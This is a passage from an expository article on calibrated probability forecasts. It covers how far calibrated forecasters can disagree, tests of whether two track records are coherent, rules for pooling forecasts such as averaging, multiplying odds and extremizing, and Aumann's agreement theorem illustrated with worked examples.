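With more forecasters, some pair can be far apart on more of the questions. Cichomski and Osękowski proved that among n calibrated forecasters, the fraction of questions on which at least one pair is 1 − d or more apart is at most nd/(1 + d), or 1 if this exceeds 1. As before, d must be below 1/2 and the limit is exact. They also report the largest possible average gap between the highest and lowest forecasts.

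| Forecasters | Some pair 90 points apart, at most | Largest average spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 50 points |
| 3 | 27% | 59 points |
| 5 | 45% | 75 points |
| 11 | 100% | 90 points |

Their construction for eleven forecasters uses 22 questions, 11 of which turn out yes. On each yes question, one forecaster says 100%, one says 10%, and the other nine say 90%. On each no question, one says 0%, one says 90%, and the other nine say 10%. The forecasters take turns in the unusual roles, so each says 100% once, says 0% once, and is badly wrong twice. Each then says 90% about ten questions, nine of which turn out yes, and 10% about ten questions, one of which turns out yes. All eleven are calibrated, and on every question two of them are 90 points apart. Yet on every question ten of the eleven are within 10 points of each other and on the correct side of 50%, so a single member can make a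 large group's spread this wide.

An older construction, the "daisy" of Dubins and Pitman, shows something similar about the highest forecast in a group. Imagine picking a random point on a flower with a round centre and n equal petals. The event is that the point lies in the centre, which has a fraction p of the area. Each observer watches one petal, and learns only whether the point is either in the centre or in that petal. If it is in neither, the observer says 0%. Otherwise the observer gives the centre's share of the area still possible,

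p / (p + (1 − p)/n) = np / (np + 1 − p).

With two petals, this is the factory record with yes and no swapped. With 81 petals and a centre that covers 10% of the flower, the formula gives 90%. Of 90 questions, 9 fall in the centre and one in each petal. Each observer says 90% about 10 questions, 9 of which turn out yes, and 0% about the other 80.

On every question, at least one of the 81 calibrated observers says 90%, although the event happens only 10% of the time. Someone who followed only the most confident observer on each question would find that 90% forecasts come true 10% of the time, so choosing the highest of several calibrated forecasts does not produce a calibrated forecaster. The daisy maximises this effect, but not how often observers contradict each other. With three petals, it produces 90-point gaps on at most 25% of questions, compared with the 27% that Cichomski and Osękowski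 reach.

### Patterns that cannot occur

Some patterns of disagreement are impossible even when the gaps are small. Suppose Dan always says 100% minus Cora's number. Then Dan gives 40% to exactly the questions to which Cora gives 60%. If both are calibrated, the answer to those questions must be yes 60% of the time and also 40% of the time, which is a contradiction. The same happens for every number except 50%, so two calibrated forecasters can follow this pattern only if both always say 50%.

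The argument also works for sets of forecasts. Suppose Cora and Dan can each pick out the same set of questions from their own forecasts alone, for example because the questions to which she gives more than 70% are exactly those to which he gives less than 30%. If both were calibrated, the frequency of yes on this set would have to be above 70% and also below 30%, so at least one of them is not calibrated. Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that calibrated forecasters cannot "agree to disagree" rests on the same idea.

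Dawid and colleagues had stated a version of this that was slightly too strong. They claimed that forecasts are not coherent if Cora's number is above a exactly when Dan's is below b, where a is at most b. Burdzy and Pitman gave a counterexample in which both forecasters always say 50%, a is 25% and b is 75%. Cora's number is always above a and Dan's is always below b, but they agree perfectly. The claim becomes correct if we add that Dan's number is sometimes above b.

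Forecasts can still move in opposite directions much of the time. Suppose Cora and Dan each say r on half of the questions and 1 − r on the other half, where r is more than 50%. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* shows that they can both be calibrated only if they give the same number on at least a fraction 2r − 1 of questions. That minimum is 80% when r is 90%, but only about a third when r is 67%.

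Six questions are enough for r = 67%. On one question both say 67% and the answer is yes. On another both say 33% and the answer is no. On two questions Cora says 67% and Dan says 33%, and the answer to one of them is yes. On the last two Cora says 33% and Dan says 67%, and the answer to one of them is yes. For each forecaster, the answer is yes on two of the three questions given 67% and on one of the three given 33%.

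The rule follows from looking at the yes and no questions separately. Half of all questions turned out yes, and calibration requires each forecaster to have said r on a fraction r of them. Both forecasters must therefore have said r on at least a fraction 2r − 1 of the yes questions. Likewise, both must have said 1 − r on at least a fraction 2r − 1 of the no questions. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2024) proves the general principle that calibration fixes how often each forecaster gives each number among the yes questions and among the no questions, but does not restrict how the two forecasters' numbers are paired within either group.

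Calibrated forecasts can have a strong negative correlation as long as they stay close together. If each of the two faults affects 47% of the machines instead of 9%, Cora forecasts 100% for machines with a motor fault and about 90% for all others, and Dan does the same for wiring faults. Both are calibrated, and their forecasts have a correlation of about −0.9 but never differ by more than about 10 points.

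### The full test

The limits on gaps and the impossible patterns are each only part of what calibration requires. Dawid and colleagues found a complete test for two forecasters, which *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* restates in a form that is easy to interpret. Choose any set of numbers that Cora uses, and let G be the questions to which she gives one of them. Choose any set of numbers that Dan uses, and let H be the questions to which he gives one of those. The test is that

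sum of Cora's forecasts over G − sum of Dan's forecasts over H ≤ number of questions in G but not in H,

and that the same holds with Cora and Dan exchanged. The two sets of forecasts are a coherent pair if and only if they pass for every choice of numbers.

A calibrated pair must pass. Cora's forecasts over G add up to the number of yes outcomes in G, because this is true for each set of questions she gives the same number. Dan's forecasts over H likewise add up to the number of yes outcomes in H. Questions in both G and H add equally to the two counts of yes outcomes. So G can have more yes outcomes than H only because of questions in G but not in H, and each of those adds at most one.

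If G and H are the same questions, the right side is zero in both directions, so the two sums must be equal, which rules out the patterns above. If G and H are almost the same, the sums must be almost equal.

The converse is harder to prove. We can arrange the questions in a table with a row for each of Cora's numbers and a column for each of Dan's. Calibration fixes the number of yes outcomes in each row and column, and no cell can have more yes outcomes than questions. Dawid and colleagues used theorems by Hans Kellerer and Volker Strassen to show that the table can be filled in whenever the forecasts pass the test. Testing only intervals, such as "all forecasts above 70%", is not enough, since *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* contains an incoherent pair that passes for every choice of intervals. If each forecaster uses ten different numbers, the full test has about a million cases. A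 computer can avoid checking them all by looking for a way to fill in the table, which is a standard linear programming problem.

Testing forecasters two at a time is not enough when there are three or more. Suppose three forecasters' numbers are independent and spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Any two of them could be calibrated together, but all three could not. Suppose a dealer trades contracts that pay $1 if the event happens. The dealer sells one to each forecaster who gives more than 67% and buys one from each who gives less than 33%, always at the price the forecaster thinks is fair. Calibrated forecasters break even on such trades on average, so the dealer would too. But the dealer takes in an average of 67 cents per event after paying for purchases, and the contracts it sold beyond those it bought pay out an average of at most 56 cents. The dealer therefore makes an average profit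 of at least 11 cents per event however the events turn out, so the three cannot all be calibrated. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* proves that any number of forecasters can be calibrated together exactly when no dealer can make a profit in this way, if the dealer may trade fractions of a contract.

### Checking two claimed track records

These results let us test claims of calibration before anyone knows the outcomes. Suppose two firms publish probabilities for the same 1,000 questions about the next decade, and each claims to be calibrated. If their average forecasts differ, at least one claim is false. If the averages match but the firms are 90 points or more apart on 250 questions, at least one claim is also false, because two calibrated forecasters can be that far apart on at most 181. The test does not show which firm is wrong.

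A pair can pass both of these checks and still fail the full test. Suppose one firm gives 60% to half of 1,000 questions and 40% to the rest, and the other firm does the opposite. Their averages are both 50%, and they are never more than 20 points apart. But of the 500 questions to which the first firm gives 60%, it expects 300 to turn out yes, while the second firm expects 200.

Comparing two forecasters' probabilities is useful when the outcomes are still unknown, or when the forecasters publish their probabilities but not their scoring. Once the outcomes are known, it is enough to check each forecaster separately. By the principle of Arieli and colleagues, if each is calibrated on the same complete list of outcomes, their forecasts are automatically a coherent pair.

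The check is much weaker on small samples. The limits apply to exact frequencies, which Dawid and colleagues define over an endless sequence of events, where chance evens out. Suppose Cora and Dan inspect 20 machines from a very large stock with the same proportion of faults as before, and both give the right probabilities for what they can see. They will be 90 points apart on five or more of the 20 about 29% of the time, even though five is 25% of the list, well above the limit of 18%. With 1,000 machines, they would be 90 points apart on about 182, give or take 12, and would almost never reach 250. A 25% share of large gaps is therefore strong evidence against calibration with 1,000 machines but hardly any with 20. Questions that tend to turn out the same way, such as seats in one election, reduce the effective length of a list further.

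Pitman's proof also gives a limit for imperfectly calibrated forecasters. In lines 2 and 3, the share of surprising outcomes can exceed d, but only by as much as the forecasters' calibration errors allow. Gaps of 1 − d or more can therefore occur on at most a fraction 2d of the questions plus the sum of the two forecasters' expected calibration errors. With the errors that Le measured on Kalshi, the limit for 90-point gaps rises from 20% to 21.6% for sports contracts and to 43% for political ones. On a short list of questions, even a good forecaster's calibration errors are large.

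## A listener who hears two different calibrated forecasts

A listener who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather hears a calibrated forecaster give a 70% chance of rain. It rains on 70% of the days with that forecast, so the listener should adopt 70% as their own probability. Then a second calibrated forecaster gives a 40% chance, and the same reasoning supports 40%. Combining several forecasts of one event into a single probability is called *pooling*.

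The listener wants P(A | X, Y), the frequency of the event among the questions on which the two forecasters gave this pair of numbers. With a long enough track record, the listener could estimate this by counting. But if each forecaster uses ten different numbers, there can be 100 pairs, and most records contain few questions for each. People therefore rely on formulas, most commonly the average.

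The average of the two forecasts can be far from the right probability. For example, suppose Ann and Ben each see one of two independent switches and forecast whether both are on.

| Switches | Ann and Ben say | Average | Frequency of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| both on | 50% and 50% | 50% | 100% |
| one on | 50% and 0% | 25% | 0% |
| both off | 0% and 0% | 0% | 0% |

A listener who knows how the forecasters get their numbers can always tell whether the event happens, because two forecasts of 50% mean that both switches are on. The average of the two forecasts is 50% when the event is certain, and 25% in the half of all cases where only one switch is on and the event is impossible.

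### No fixed average can be right

The philosopher Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, proved that averaging fails for every pair of forecasters who sometimes differ. Someone who listens to two forecasters might want all of the following:

1. The listener is not certain that the two forecasts will be the same.
2. On hearing only the first forecast, the listener adopts it.
3. On hearing only the second forecast, the listener adopts it.
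4. On hearing both, the listener adopts the weighted average wX + (1 − w)Y, with the same w every time, strictly between 0 and 1.

No set of probabilities can satisfy all four conditions. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, credit the result to the 1995 paper by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera.

The proof works whether P stands for the listener's beliefs or for frequencies on a track record.

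1. Take the days on which the first forecaster says x. The event happens on a fraction x of them. If the weighted average is always right, this fraction also equals wx + (1 − w) times the second forecaster's average forecast on those days. The second forecaster's average on those days must therefore be x.
2. Multiplying by x and averaging over all days gives E[XY] = E[X²], where E stands for the average over all days.
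3. The same argument with the forecasters exchanged gives E[XY] = E[Y²].
4. Hence E[(X − Y)²] = E[X²] − 2E[XY] + E[Y²] = 0. A square is never negative, so the forecasters never differed.

Schwarz's blog post *How to serve two epistemic masters*, a reply to Gallow, gives an informal argument that covers more than weighted averages. Suppose 1% is the lowest forecast that either forecaster ever gives, and the first forecaster gives it. On those days the second says 1% or more. If the second sometimes says more, any rule that lands strictly between two different forecasts will give more than 1% on average over those days, although the event happens on exactly 1% of them. So the second forecaster must also say 1% on all of those days. We can set those days aside and repeat the argument with the next-lowest forecast until no days are left. Pettigrew and Weisberg report that Snow Zhang proved the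 general result for any finite number of cases.

Averaging two forecasts can go wrong because of what the listener does when the forecasters agree. In Gallow's example, a friend remembers that both forecasters gave a probability of 1/3, but not whether it was for rain or for dry weather. Each forecast of rain was therefore 1/3 or 2/3. Gallow can derive a contradiction just by assuming that the listener adopts the shared number when the forecasters agree.

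For example, Cora and Dan each gave 67% or 33% on six questions. They differed on four, and half of those answers were yes, matching their average forecast of 50%. They agreed on the other two, where the answer was yes when both said 67% and no when both said 33%, so their shared forecast was too cautious.

When Cora and Dan both say 67% or both say 33%, their shared forecast must be wrong in at least one of these cases. If events happened 67% of the time when both said 67%, Cora's calibration would require the same rate on the questions where she said 67% and Dan said 33%. If events happened 33% of the time when both said 33%, Dan's calibration would require a 33% rate on those same questions. The rate can't be both 67% and 33%, so the shared forecast can't be right in both cases.

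### What the listener can give up

Gallow suspects that the mistake is to defer to both forecasters individually. One alternative is to defer to neither, and Gallow gives probabilities for the friend's story under which the listener can always take the plain average. Under those probabilities, however, a listener who hears only one forecast, of 33%, must believe 42%. The other alternative is to rank the forecasters and always follow the top-ranked one.

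Deferring to neither forecaster may be reasonable in the friend's story, because the friend's report already draws on both forecasts. A forecaster who is calibrated over all days may not be calibrated on days selected using the other's forecast. For instance, whenever Ann and Ben both say 50%, Ann's forecast is wrong. But this reason for not deferring doesn't apply to a listener who has heard only one forecast, from someone known to be calibrated.

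That leaves the fixed average, which Schwarz argues we should give up. He considers two very different sources, the objective chance of rain tomorrow and what he will believe tomorrow. He now gives rain a probability of 60%. Tomorrow he may see rain, see that it is dry, fail to look outside, or see fog that raises his probability only to 70%. Suppose the objective chance today is 80%.

| What happens tomorrow | His belief tomorrow | How likely, if the chance is 80% | Right probability, given both numbers |
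|---|---|---|---|
| He sees rain | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| He sees that it is dry | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| He doesn't look | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| He sees only fog | 70% | 20% | 75% |

The right probabilities, weighted by how likely each case is, average to 80%, so he can defer to the chance. He also chose the numbers so that he can defer to his future belief. But no single weighting of the two gives the right probability in every case in the table. The right probability is tomorrow's belief if he sees the weather, today's chance if he doesn't look, and the midpoint between them if there is fog.

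In the alternating weather, a listener can always follow the forecaster who knows the pattern and still believe 50% when they hear only the constant forecaster. This contradicts another claim by Schwarz, that always following one source is incompatible with deferring to the other when it speaks alone. Gallow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it requires w to be strictly between 0 and 1.

### Why the average still scores well

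Ann and Ben each have a Brier score of 0.125. Their average scores 0.094, which is better than either. Let M be the average of X and Y, and let A be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

(M − A)² = ½(X − A)² + ½(Y − A)² − ¼(X − Y)².

The squared error of the average of two forecasts equals the mean of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between them. Ann and Ben differ by 50 points half the time, so their mean squared gap is 0.125, and a quarter of that is 0.031. The mean of their squared errors is also 0.125, so the average forecast has a mean squared error of 0.094.

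The identity holds for any forecasts, calibrated or not, and for any number in place of A. With the base rate in place of A, it shows that the variance of the average is also lower than the mean of the two variances, by the same quarter of the mean squared gap. But a calibrated forecaster with a lower Brier score must have forecasts that vary more, so the average of two calibrated forecasters cannot be calibrated unless they never differ. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves this for weighted averages of any number of forecasters and calls such averages underconfident, meaning too close to the middle.

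In the switch example, the average sorts the cases perfectly. Every case where the average is 50% turns out yes, and every other case turns out no. The refinement part of its score is zero, so the whole 0.094 is calibration error. A listener who noticed this could read "50%" as 100% and "25%" as 0%, and would never be wrong.

### Peers who disagree

Philosophers have discussed a version of this problem in which the listener is one of the two forecasters. An *epistemic peer* is someone who has the same evidence as you and is equally good at judging it. The *equal-weight view*, as Weatherson (2013) states it in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, is that you should respond to a disagreement with a peer by moving halfway to the peer's probability. Weatherson objects that not everyone believes this view, so anyone who does should become less confident of it.

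Gallow's theorem is a more direct objection. Before you and a peer look at the evidence, unless you are certain that your forecasts won't conflict, you cannot plan to do all three of these things: trust your own forecast if you hear only yours, trust the peer's if you hear only theirs, and split the difference if the two conflict. Jehle and Fitelson likewise conclude in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* that the most obvious ways to state that view in terms of probabilities do not work.

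Equal weight may still be a good habit, even if it cannot be exactly right. *Calibrated probabilities and the epistemology of disagreement* (Lam 2013) compares it with keeping your own probability ("staying the course"). If reliability is measured by calibration, peers are easy to find, but giving them equal weight generally makes you less reliable than staying the course. Equal weight always makes you more reliable when the measure is the Brier score, although peers are then much harder to find.

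If peers are forecasters who are equally well calibrated, then any two perfectly calibrated forecasters are peers, even the barometer owner and the neighbour who says 40% every day. If their forecasts differ, the average of the two is not calibrated. Forecasters who are not calibrated can gain from averaging, because their errors may cancel. If it rains on half of all days, and one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 40%, their average is perfectly calibrated. If peers are instead forecasters with equal Brier scores, the identity guarantees that their average has a better Brier score than either of theirs if they ever differ.

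The Brier score is the better guide because it reflects both the loss of calibration and the gain from the other person's information. But averaging is guaranteed to improve the score only for peers with equal scores. If the barometer owner gave the neighbour's forecast equal weight, the owner's score would worsen from 0.15 to 0.17. Even between equals, averaging is better than keeping one's own forecast but not necessarily the best option. Ann and Ben could both score a perfect zero by working out P(A | X, Y).

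### Multiplying the odds

Schwarz mentions two investigators who study different evidence about a crime and each conclude that Jones is 80% likely to be guilty. A listener might well end up above 80%, since each investigator has found something the other has not. An average of their forecasts can't exceed 80%, but a rule that multiplies their odds can.

The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so 80% corresponds to odds of 4. By Bayes' theorem, a forecaster's odds are the starting odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the event happens than if it does not. Suppose that the two forecasters' evidence is independent among the cases where the event happens, and also among the cases where it does not. Then the strengths multiply, and

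combined odds = (first forecaster's odds × second forecaster's odds) / starting odds.

We divide by the starting odds because both forecasts already include them. If the starting probability is 50%, the starting odds are 1, so we just multiply the two forecasters' odds. Two forecasts of 80%, each with odds of 4, then give odds of 16, or 94%. Kenny Easwaran and three co-authors defended this rule in 2016, and Pettigrew and Weisberg call it "upco". In one of Pettigrew and Weisberg's examples, two people each toss the same coin 20 times in private. One gets 5 heads and the other gets 15. Averaging their opinions about the coin's bias produces a curve with two humps, as if the coin were probably biased one way or the other. Multiplying their opinions produces exactly the opinion of someone who saw all 40 tosses, 20 of them heads.

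The rule can also serve a listener who would defer to either forecaster alone. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that if the listener and both forecasters share a prior, and the evidence is independent in the sense above, then dividing by the starting odds always gives the right answer. The two forecasters can differ, and Gallow's theorem does not apply, because the result often lies outside the range between their forecasts. The rule fails if the same two people use it repeatedly because, as Pettigrew and Weisberg point out, the evidence from the first round then counts twice.

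The combined probability depends on the starting probability. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* describes two doctors who each give a patient a 90% chance of being healthy, one after looking at an MRI scan and the other after looking at a blood test. If the tests are independent in the same sense and the starting probability was 50%, the combined probability is 99%. With a starting probability of 80%, it is 95%. With a starting probability of 90%, neither test changed the probability, so it stays at 90%. With a starting probability of 95%, each test lowered the probability slightly, and the combined probability is 81%.

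### The answer depends on shared evidence

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, describe a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it, and it lands heads. A forecaster who sees this should say there is a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. If two forecasters both say 2/3 after seeing the same toss, the listener should also say 2/3. If they saw different tosses of the same coin, the listener should say 4/5. The forecasts are identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can be right in both.

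In *Mixing Expert Opinion*, Weatherson (2021) works through cases where two forecasters' evidence partly overlaps. Carmen has an urn with 25 white and 25 black marbles. She secretly marks one at random and puts it in a jar with nine others. Ivy sees the jar and estimates the probability that the marked marble is white. She can't tell which one is marked, so her answer is the share of white marbles in the jar. Carmen then replaces some or all of the unmarked marbles with new ones from the urn and shows the jar to Zack, who answers the same question. A third person hears both answers.

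Suppose Ivy says 60% and Zack says 80%.

| What the listener knows about the jars | Right probability |
|---|---|
| Carmen replaced two of the nine unmarked marbles | 75% |
| Carmen replaced all nine | 86% |
| One of them saw 20 marbles and the other saw 10 of those 20, but the listener doesn't know who saw which | 80% |

The first answer comes from counting. Replacing two marbles raised the number of white ones from six to eight, so Carmen took out two black marbles and put in two white ones. The eight that stayed were six white and two black, and the marked marble is equally likely to be any of them. The second answer comes from multiplying the odds, since the jars share only the marked marble. In the third case, where the expert with the larger jar rounds to the nearest 10%, the best simple rule is to follow whoever is further from the starting probability of 50%, because a stronger opinion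 usually reflects more evidence.

The average, 70%, is wrong in all three cases. When the experts share some of their evidence, Weatherson suggests mixing the multiplied odds with their square root, the geometric average. The weight on the multiplied odds is the share of the evidence that the experts do not have in common. If we take that share to be two ninths in the first case, the mixture gives 74%, close to the exact 75%.

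Multiplying odds also fails for Ann and Ben, although their switches are independent. When both say 50%, the odds are 1 × 1, so the rule gives 50% for an event that is certain. Dividing the product by the starting odds of 1/3 raises the forecast only to 75%.

| Rule | Both say 50% | One says 50%, the other 0% | Both say 0% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0.094 |
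| Multiplied odds | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.063 |
| Multiplied odds, divided by starting odds | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0.016 |
| P(A \| X, Y) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The forecasts are not independent when the event fails. The event fails in three equally likely cases, and Ann says 50% in one of them and Ben in another. If their forecasts were independent in these cases, both would say 50% in one ninth of them. But they never both say 50% when the event fails, so two forecasts of 50% are much stronger evidence for the event than the formula implies.

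Knowing that the forecasts are independent is not enough to determine the right pooled probability either. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar construct a family of cases in which the forecasts look the same but the right pooled probability differs. For example, suppose two forecasters each say 60% half the time and 40% half the time, independently of each other. All three rows below are possible.

| Both say 60% | They differ | Both say 40% |
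|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 20% | 60% |
| 40% | 80% | 0% |

Each entry is how often the event happens. Both forecasters are calibrated in every row. For instance, in the last row the event happens on 40% of the questions where both say 60% and on 80% of those where only the first says 60%, which averages to 60%. The last two rows are odd, and a listener would need a reason to expect them. But the forecasts don't rule them out, and the listener can tell the rows apart only from the outcomes.

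For this reason Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, argue that people should combine their evidence instead of their probabilities. In their example, Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and Beatrice has seen 3 heads in 10. Both give heads a probability of 30%. If the next ten tosses all come up heads, someone who counts all 110 earlier tosses should move to about 36%, while someone with only Beatrice's ten should move to 65%. If Ahmed and Beatrice can talk, they can also find out which tosses they both saw and count those once. Babic and colleagues concede that a listener who hears only the probabilities cannot combine the evidence this way. For that case, they offer their method as a standard for judging which pooled probabilities are reasonable.

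### Pushing the average outwards

Many forecasting researchers correct underconfident averages by *extremizing*, which means moving the average towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar studied when this helps and by how much. In their model, an event happens if the sum of many small pieces of information, some positive and some negative, is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and gives the correct probability of the event given that sum.

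Suppose two forecasters each see 30% of the available information and both say 70%. If they see the same information, the right pooled probability is 70%. If half of what each sees is shared, it is 77%, and if nothing is shared, it is 92%. The pooled probability should move further from the forecasters' average, toward 0% or 100%, when there are more forecasters or their sources are more varied, and less far when they collaborate more.

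The model also partly explains why extremizing works on large sets of real questions. Satopää and his co-authors averaged the forecasts on a scale that stretches out the numbers near 0% and 100%, and compared the result with the forecast of someone who had all the forecasters' information. They proved that if some forecasters have more information than others, the average more likely than not needs to move towards the nearer of 0% and 100%. Moving it can still make the forecast worse on a particular question. Extremizing also does nothing for Ann and Ben when both switches are on, because their average is exactly 50%, which is equally far from both ends.

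### Disagreement that is only noise

The forecasters so far have differed because they know different things. Real forecasters also make random errors, which a listener should treat differently. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, explain the difference with a close variant of the switch example. The event is two heads in two tosses of a fair coin, and a forecaster who learns the first toss says 0% or 50%, as Ann does. Suppose instead that the forecaster is told about an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one. The forecasts are again 0% or 50%, equally often, but they are independent of the outcome.

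The second forecaster is not calibrated, since the event happens a quarter of the time whatever the forecast. If many forecasters make this mistake with separate coins, their average will be close to 25%, which is the right probability for people who know nothing about the tosses. Averaging therefore works well for removing noise here, and extremizing would make the average less accurate.

A listener usually doesn't know how much of a disagreement is noise. *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions*, a paper by Satopää, presents a rule that estimates this from the size of the disagreement. Calibrated forecasts can differ only so much, so the rule treats disagreement beyond what different information could explain as noise. It needs only the forecasts and the forecasters' common prior, not past results, and it weights each possible division between noise and information by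 how well that division fits the forecasts.

The documentation for braggR, a free program that applies the rule, includes an example with five forecasts of 50%, 31%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%, and a common prior of 50%. The rule attributes about a third of the disagreement to different information and two thirds to noise. The pooled probability is 14%, far below the forecasts' average of 34%, though the range of plausible values runs from 0.2% to 28%.

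Satopää tested the rule on forecasts from a four-year geopolitical tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. The rule's Brier score was about 20% better than that of simple averaging and 10% to 25% better than those of other common methods. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) used data from the same tournament to find where such gains come from. For untrained people forecasting 30 days before a question closed, averaging their probabilities improved the expected Brier score by about 0.05. Reducing noise improved the score by 0.07, but the average was biased towards 50% and lost some of the forecasters' information, which worsened the score by 0.02. Satopää's rule reduced both noise and bias and made better use of the information. With only five forecasts it did as well as the best kind of averaging, and it gained more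 than averaging did as the crowd grew. Averages of calibrated forecasts are miscalibrated, and almost all of the rule's advantage came from better calibration.

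## Two forecasters who tell each other their probabilities

A listener who hears two calibrated forecasts often can't work out the right probability without knowing the evidence behind them. The forecasters are in a better position because each has private evidence and, after hearing the other's number, can revise and announce again. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that two people with a common prior cannot give an event different probabilities if those probabilities are common knowledge.

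Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than both people knowing it.

### Knowing each other's numbers is not enough

One of Aumann's examples can be described as a card game. Someone draws one of four cards at random, numbered 1 to 4, and Cora and Dan each give a probability that it is a winning card, which is a 1 or a 4. Cora learns only whether the card is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair (3 or 4). Each pair contains one winning card, so she always says 50%. Dan learns only whether the card is a 4. If it is, he says 100%. If it isn't, one of the three remaining cards wins, so he says 33%.

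Suppose the card is a 1. Cora says 50% and Dan says 33%. Cora knows Dan's number, because she knows that the card isn't a 4. Dan knows Cora's number, because she always says 50%. So they disagree even though each knows the other's number and both have reasoned correctly from the same starting point.

But their numbers are not common knowledge. As far as Dan can tell, the card might be a 3. In that case Cora could not rule out a 4, so she would not know whether Dan says 33% or 100%. So Dan doesn't know that Cora knows his number.

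### Why common knowledge forces agreement

The proof of the theorem takes a few lines.

1. Start from the case that actually occurred. Add every case that Cora cannot tell apart from it. Then add every case that Dan cannot tell apart from any of those, then every case that Cora cannot tell apart from any of those, and continue until nothing new appears. Call the resulting set F.
2. Something is common knowledge exactly when it is true in every case in F, because each further "knows that the other knows" reaches one step further along this chain.
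3. Suppose it is common knowledge that Cora says x and Dan says y. Then Cora says x in every case in F, and Dan says y in every case in F.
4. Divide F into groups of cases that look the same to Cora. Each group is complete, because step 1 would have added any missing member. The event has probability x within each group, so it has probability x within F as a whole.
5. Divide F into Dan's groups instead. By the same argument, the event has probability y within F.
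6. The event has only one probability within F, so x = y.

In the card game, F contains all four cards. Starting from the 1, we add the 2 using Cora's view, the 3 using Dan's, and the 4 using Cora's again. Dan does not give the same probability for all four cards, so step 3 does not apply.

The last step depends on the common prior, because if Cora and Dan had started with different probabilities for the cases, the event could have two different probabilities within F. The same argument ruled out opposite forecasts earlier on a track record, where equal weights on the questions serve as the common prior. But ordinary calibration is not quite enough here, because a calibrated forecaster may ignore evidence. The constant forecaster in the alternating weather could hear "100%" on every odd day, answer "50%", and remain calibrated.

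### Taking turns

The theorem describes the probabilities two people can end up with after a conversation, but not how they reach them. In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), John Geanakoplos and Heracles Polemarchakis studied what happens when two people with a common prior take turns announcing their current probabilities.

In the card game, with a 1 on the table, Cora first says 50%. Dan learns nothing from this, because she would have said it with any card. Dan says 33%, which implies that the card isn't a 4. Cora already knew that, so she says 50% again. If the card had been a 3, Dan's 33% would have ruled out the 4, the only winning card in the upper pair, and Cora would have said 0%. Her second 50% therefore rules out the 3, so Dan is left with the 1 and the 2 and moves to 50%.

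Cora persuades Dan by repeating her probability. For any number n, *We Can't Disagree Forever* constructs a case in which two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and agree on the last. Each announcement narrows down the possibilities, but to an outside observer the two would look stubborn until they suddenly agreed.

If there are finitely many cases, the exchange must end, because each announcement that gives the other person new information rules out at least one case. After that, both probabilities are common knowledge, so they are equal.

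In the example of Ann and Ben's two switches, the event is that both are on. Their conversation is short. Ann, who sees switch 1, speaks first.

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Ann says | Ben replies | Ann says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| on | off | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| off | on | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| off | off | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ben can infer from Ann's 50% that switch 1 is on, and from her 0% that it is off. He then knows the state of both switches, and Ann learns the outcome from his reply. When both switches are on, Ben reaches 100% because he uses Ann's number as evidence about her switch. None of the simple pooling formulas reached 100% in that case.

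Unlike hagglers, two forecasters who share their probabilities can start at the same number and both move away from it, as Ann and Ben do when both switches are on. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on LessWrong gives another example. Someone tosses a coin twice, and the coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands tails 90% of the time. Abigail and Benjamin each see one toss, but neither knows whether they saw the same one. Both saw heads, so both give a 90% chance that the coin favours heads. When Abigail announces her probability, Benjamin moves to 94%, because she may have seen the other toss. If they told each other which toss they saw, they would end at 90% if it was the same toss and 99% if it wasn't.

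A listener's revised forecasts also follow a rule, which Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004), credits to the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose Bob gives a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice then says 90%. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next forecast to be 90% on average, not 10% or 15%. Bob now has both her number and his own evidence, so he might say 85% or 95%, but his forecasts must average 90% over all the cases in which she says 90%. In the table, Ben's replies to Ann's 50% are 100% and 0% equally often, which average 50%.

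Few real arguments go like this, but it is hard to tell from the probabilities alone that a conversation is irrational. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) concludes that any finite conversation, however crazy it sounds, is rational in some context.

### Exactly one switch

If the event is instead "exactly one switch is on", Ann and Ben each say 50% whatever they see. Whether Ann's switch is on or off, the event happens when Ben's is in the opposite position, which is half the time. The same reasoning applies to Ben.

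Their announcements carry no information, and they can repeat them for ever. It is common knowledge from the start that both say 50%, exactly as the theorem requires. But if either of them mentioned the position of their switch, the other would know the answer at once. Each has a Brier score of 0.25, the same as someone who has seen neither switch, while their joint evidence would give a score of 0. *Agreement does not mean that the forecasters have used all the evidence they hold between them.*

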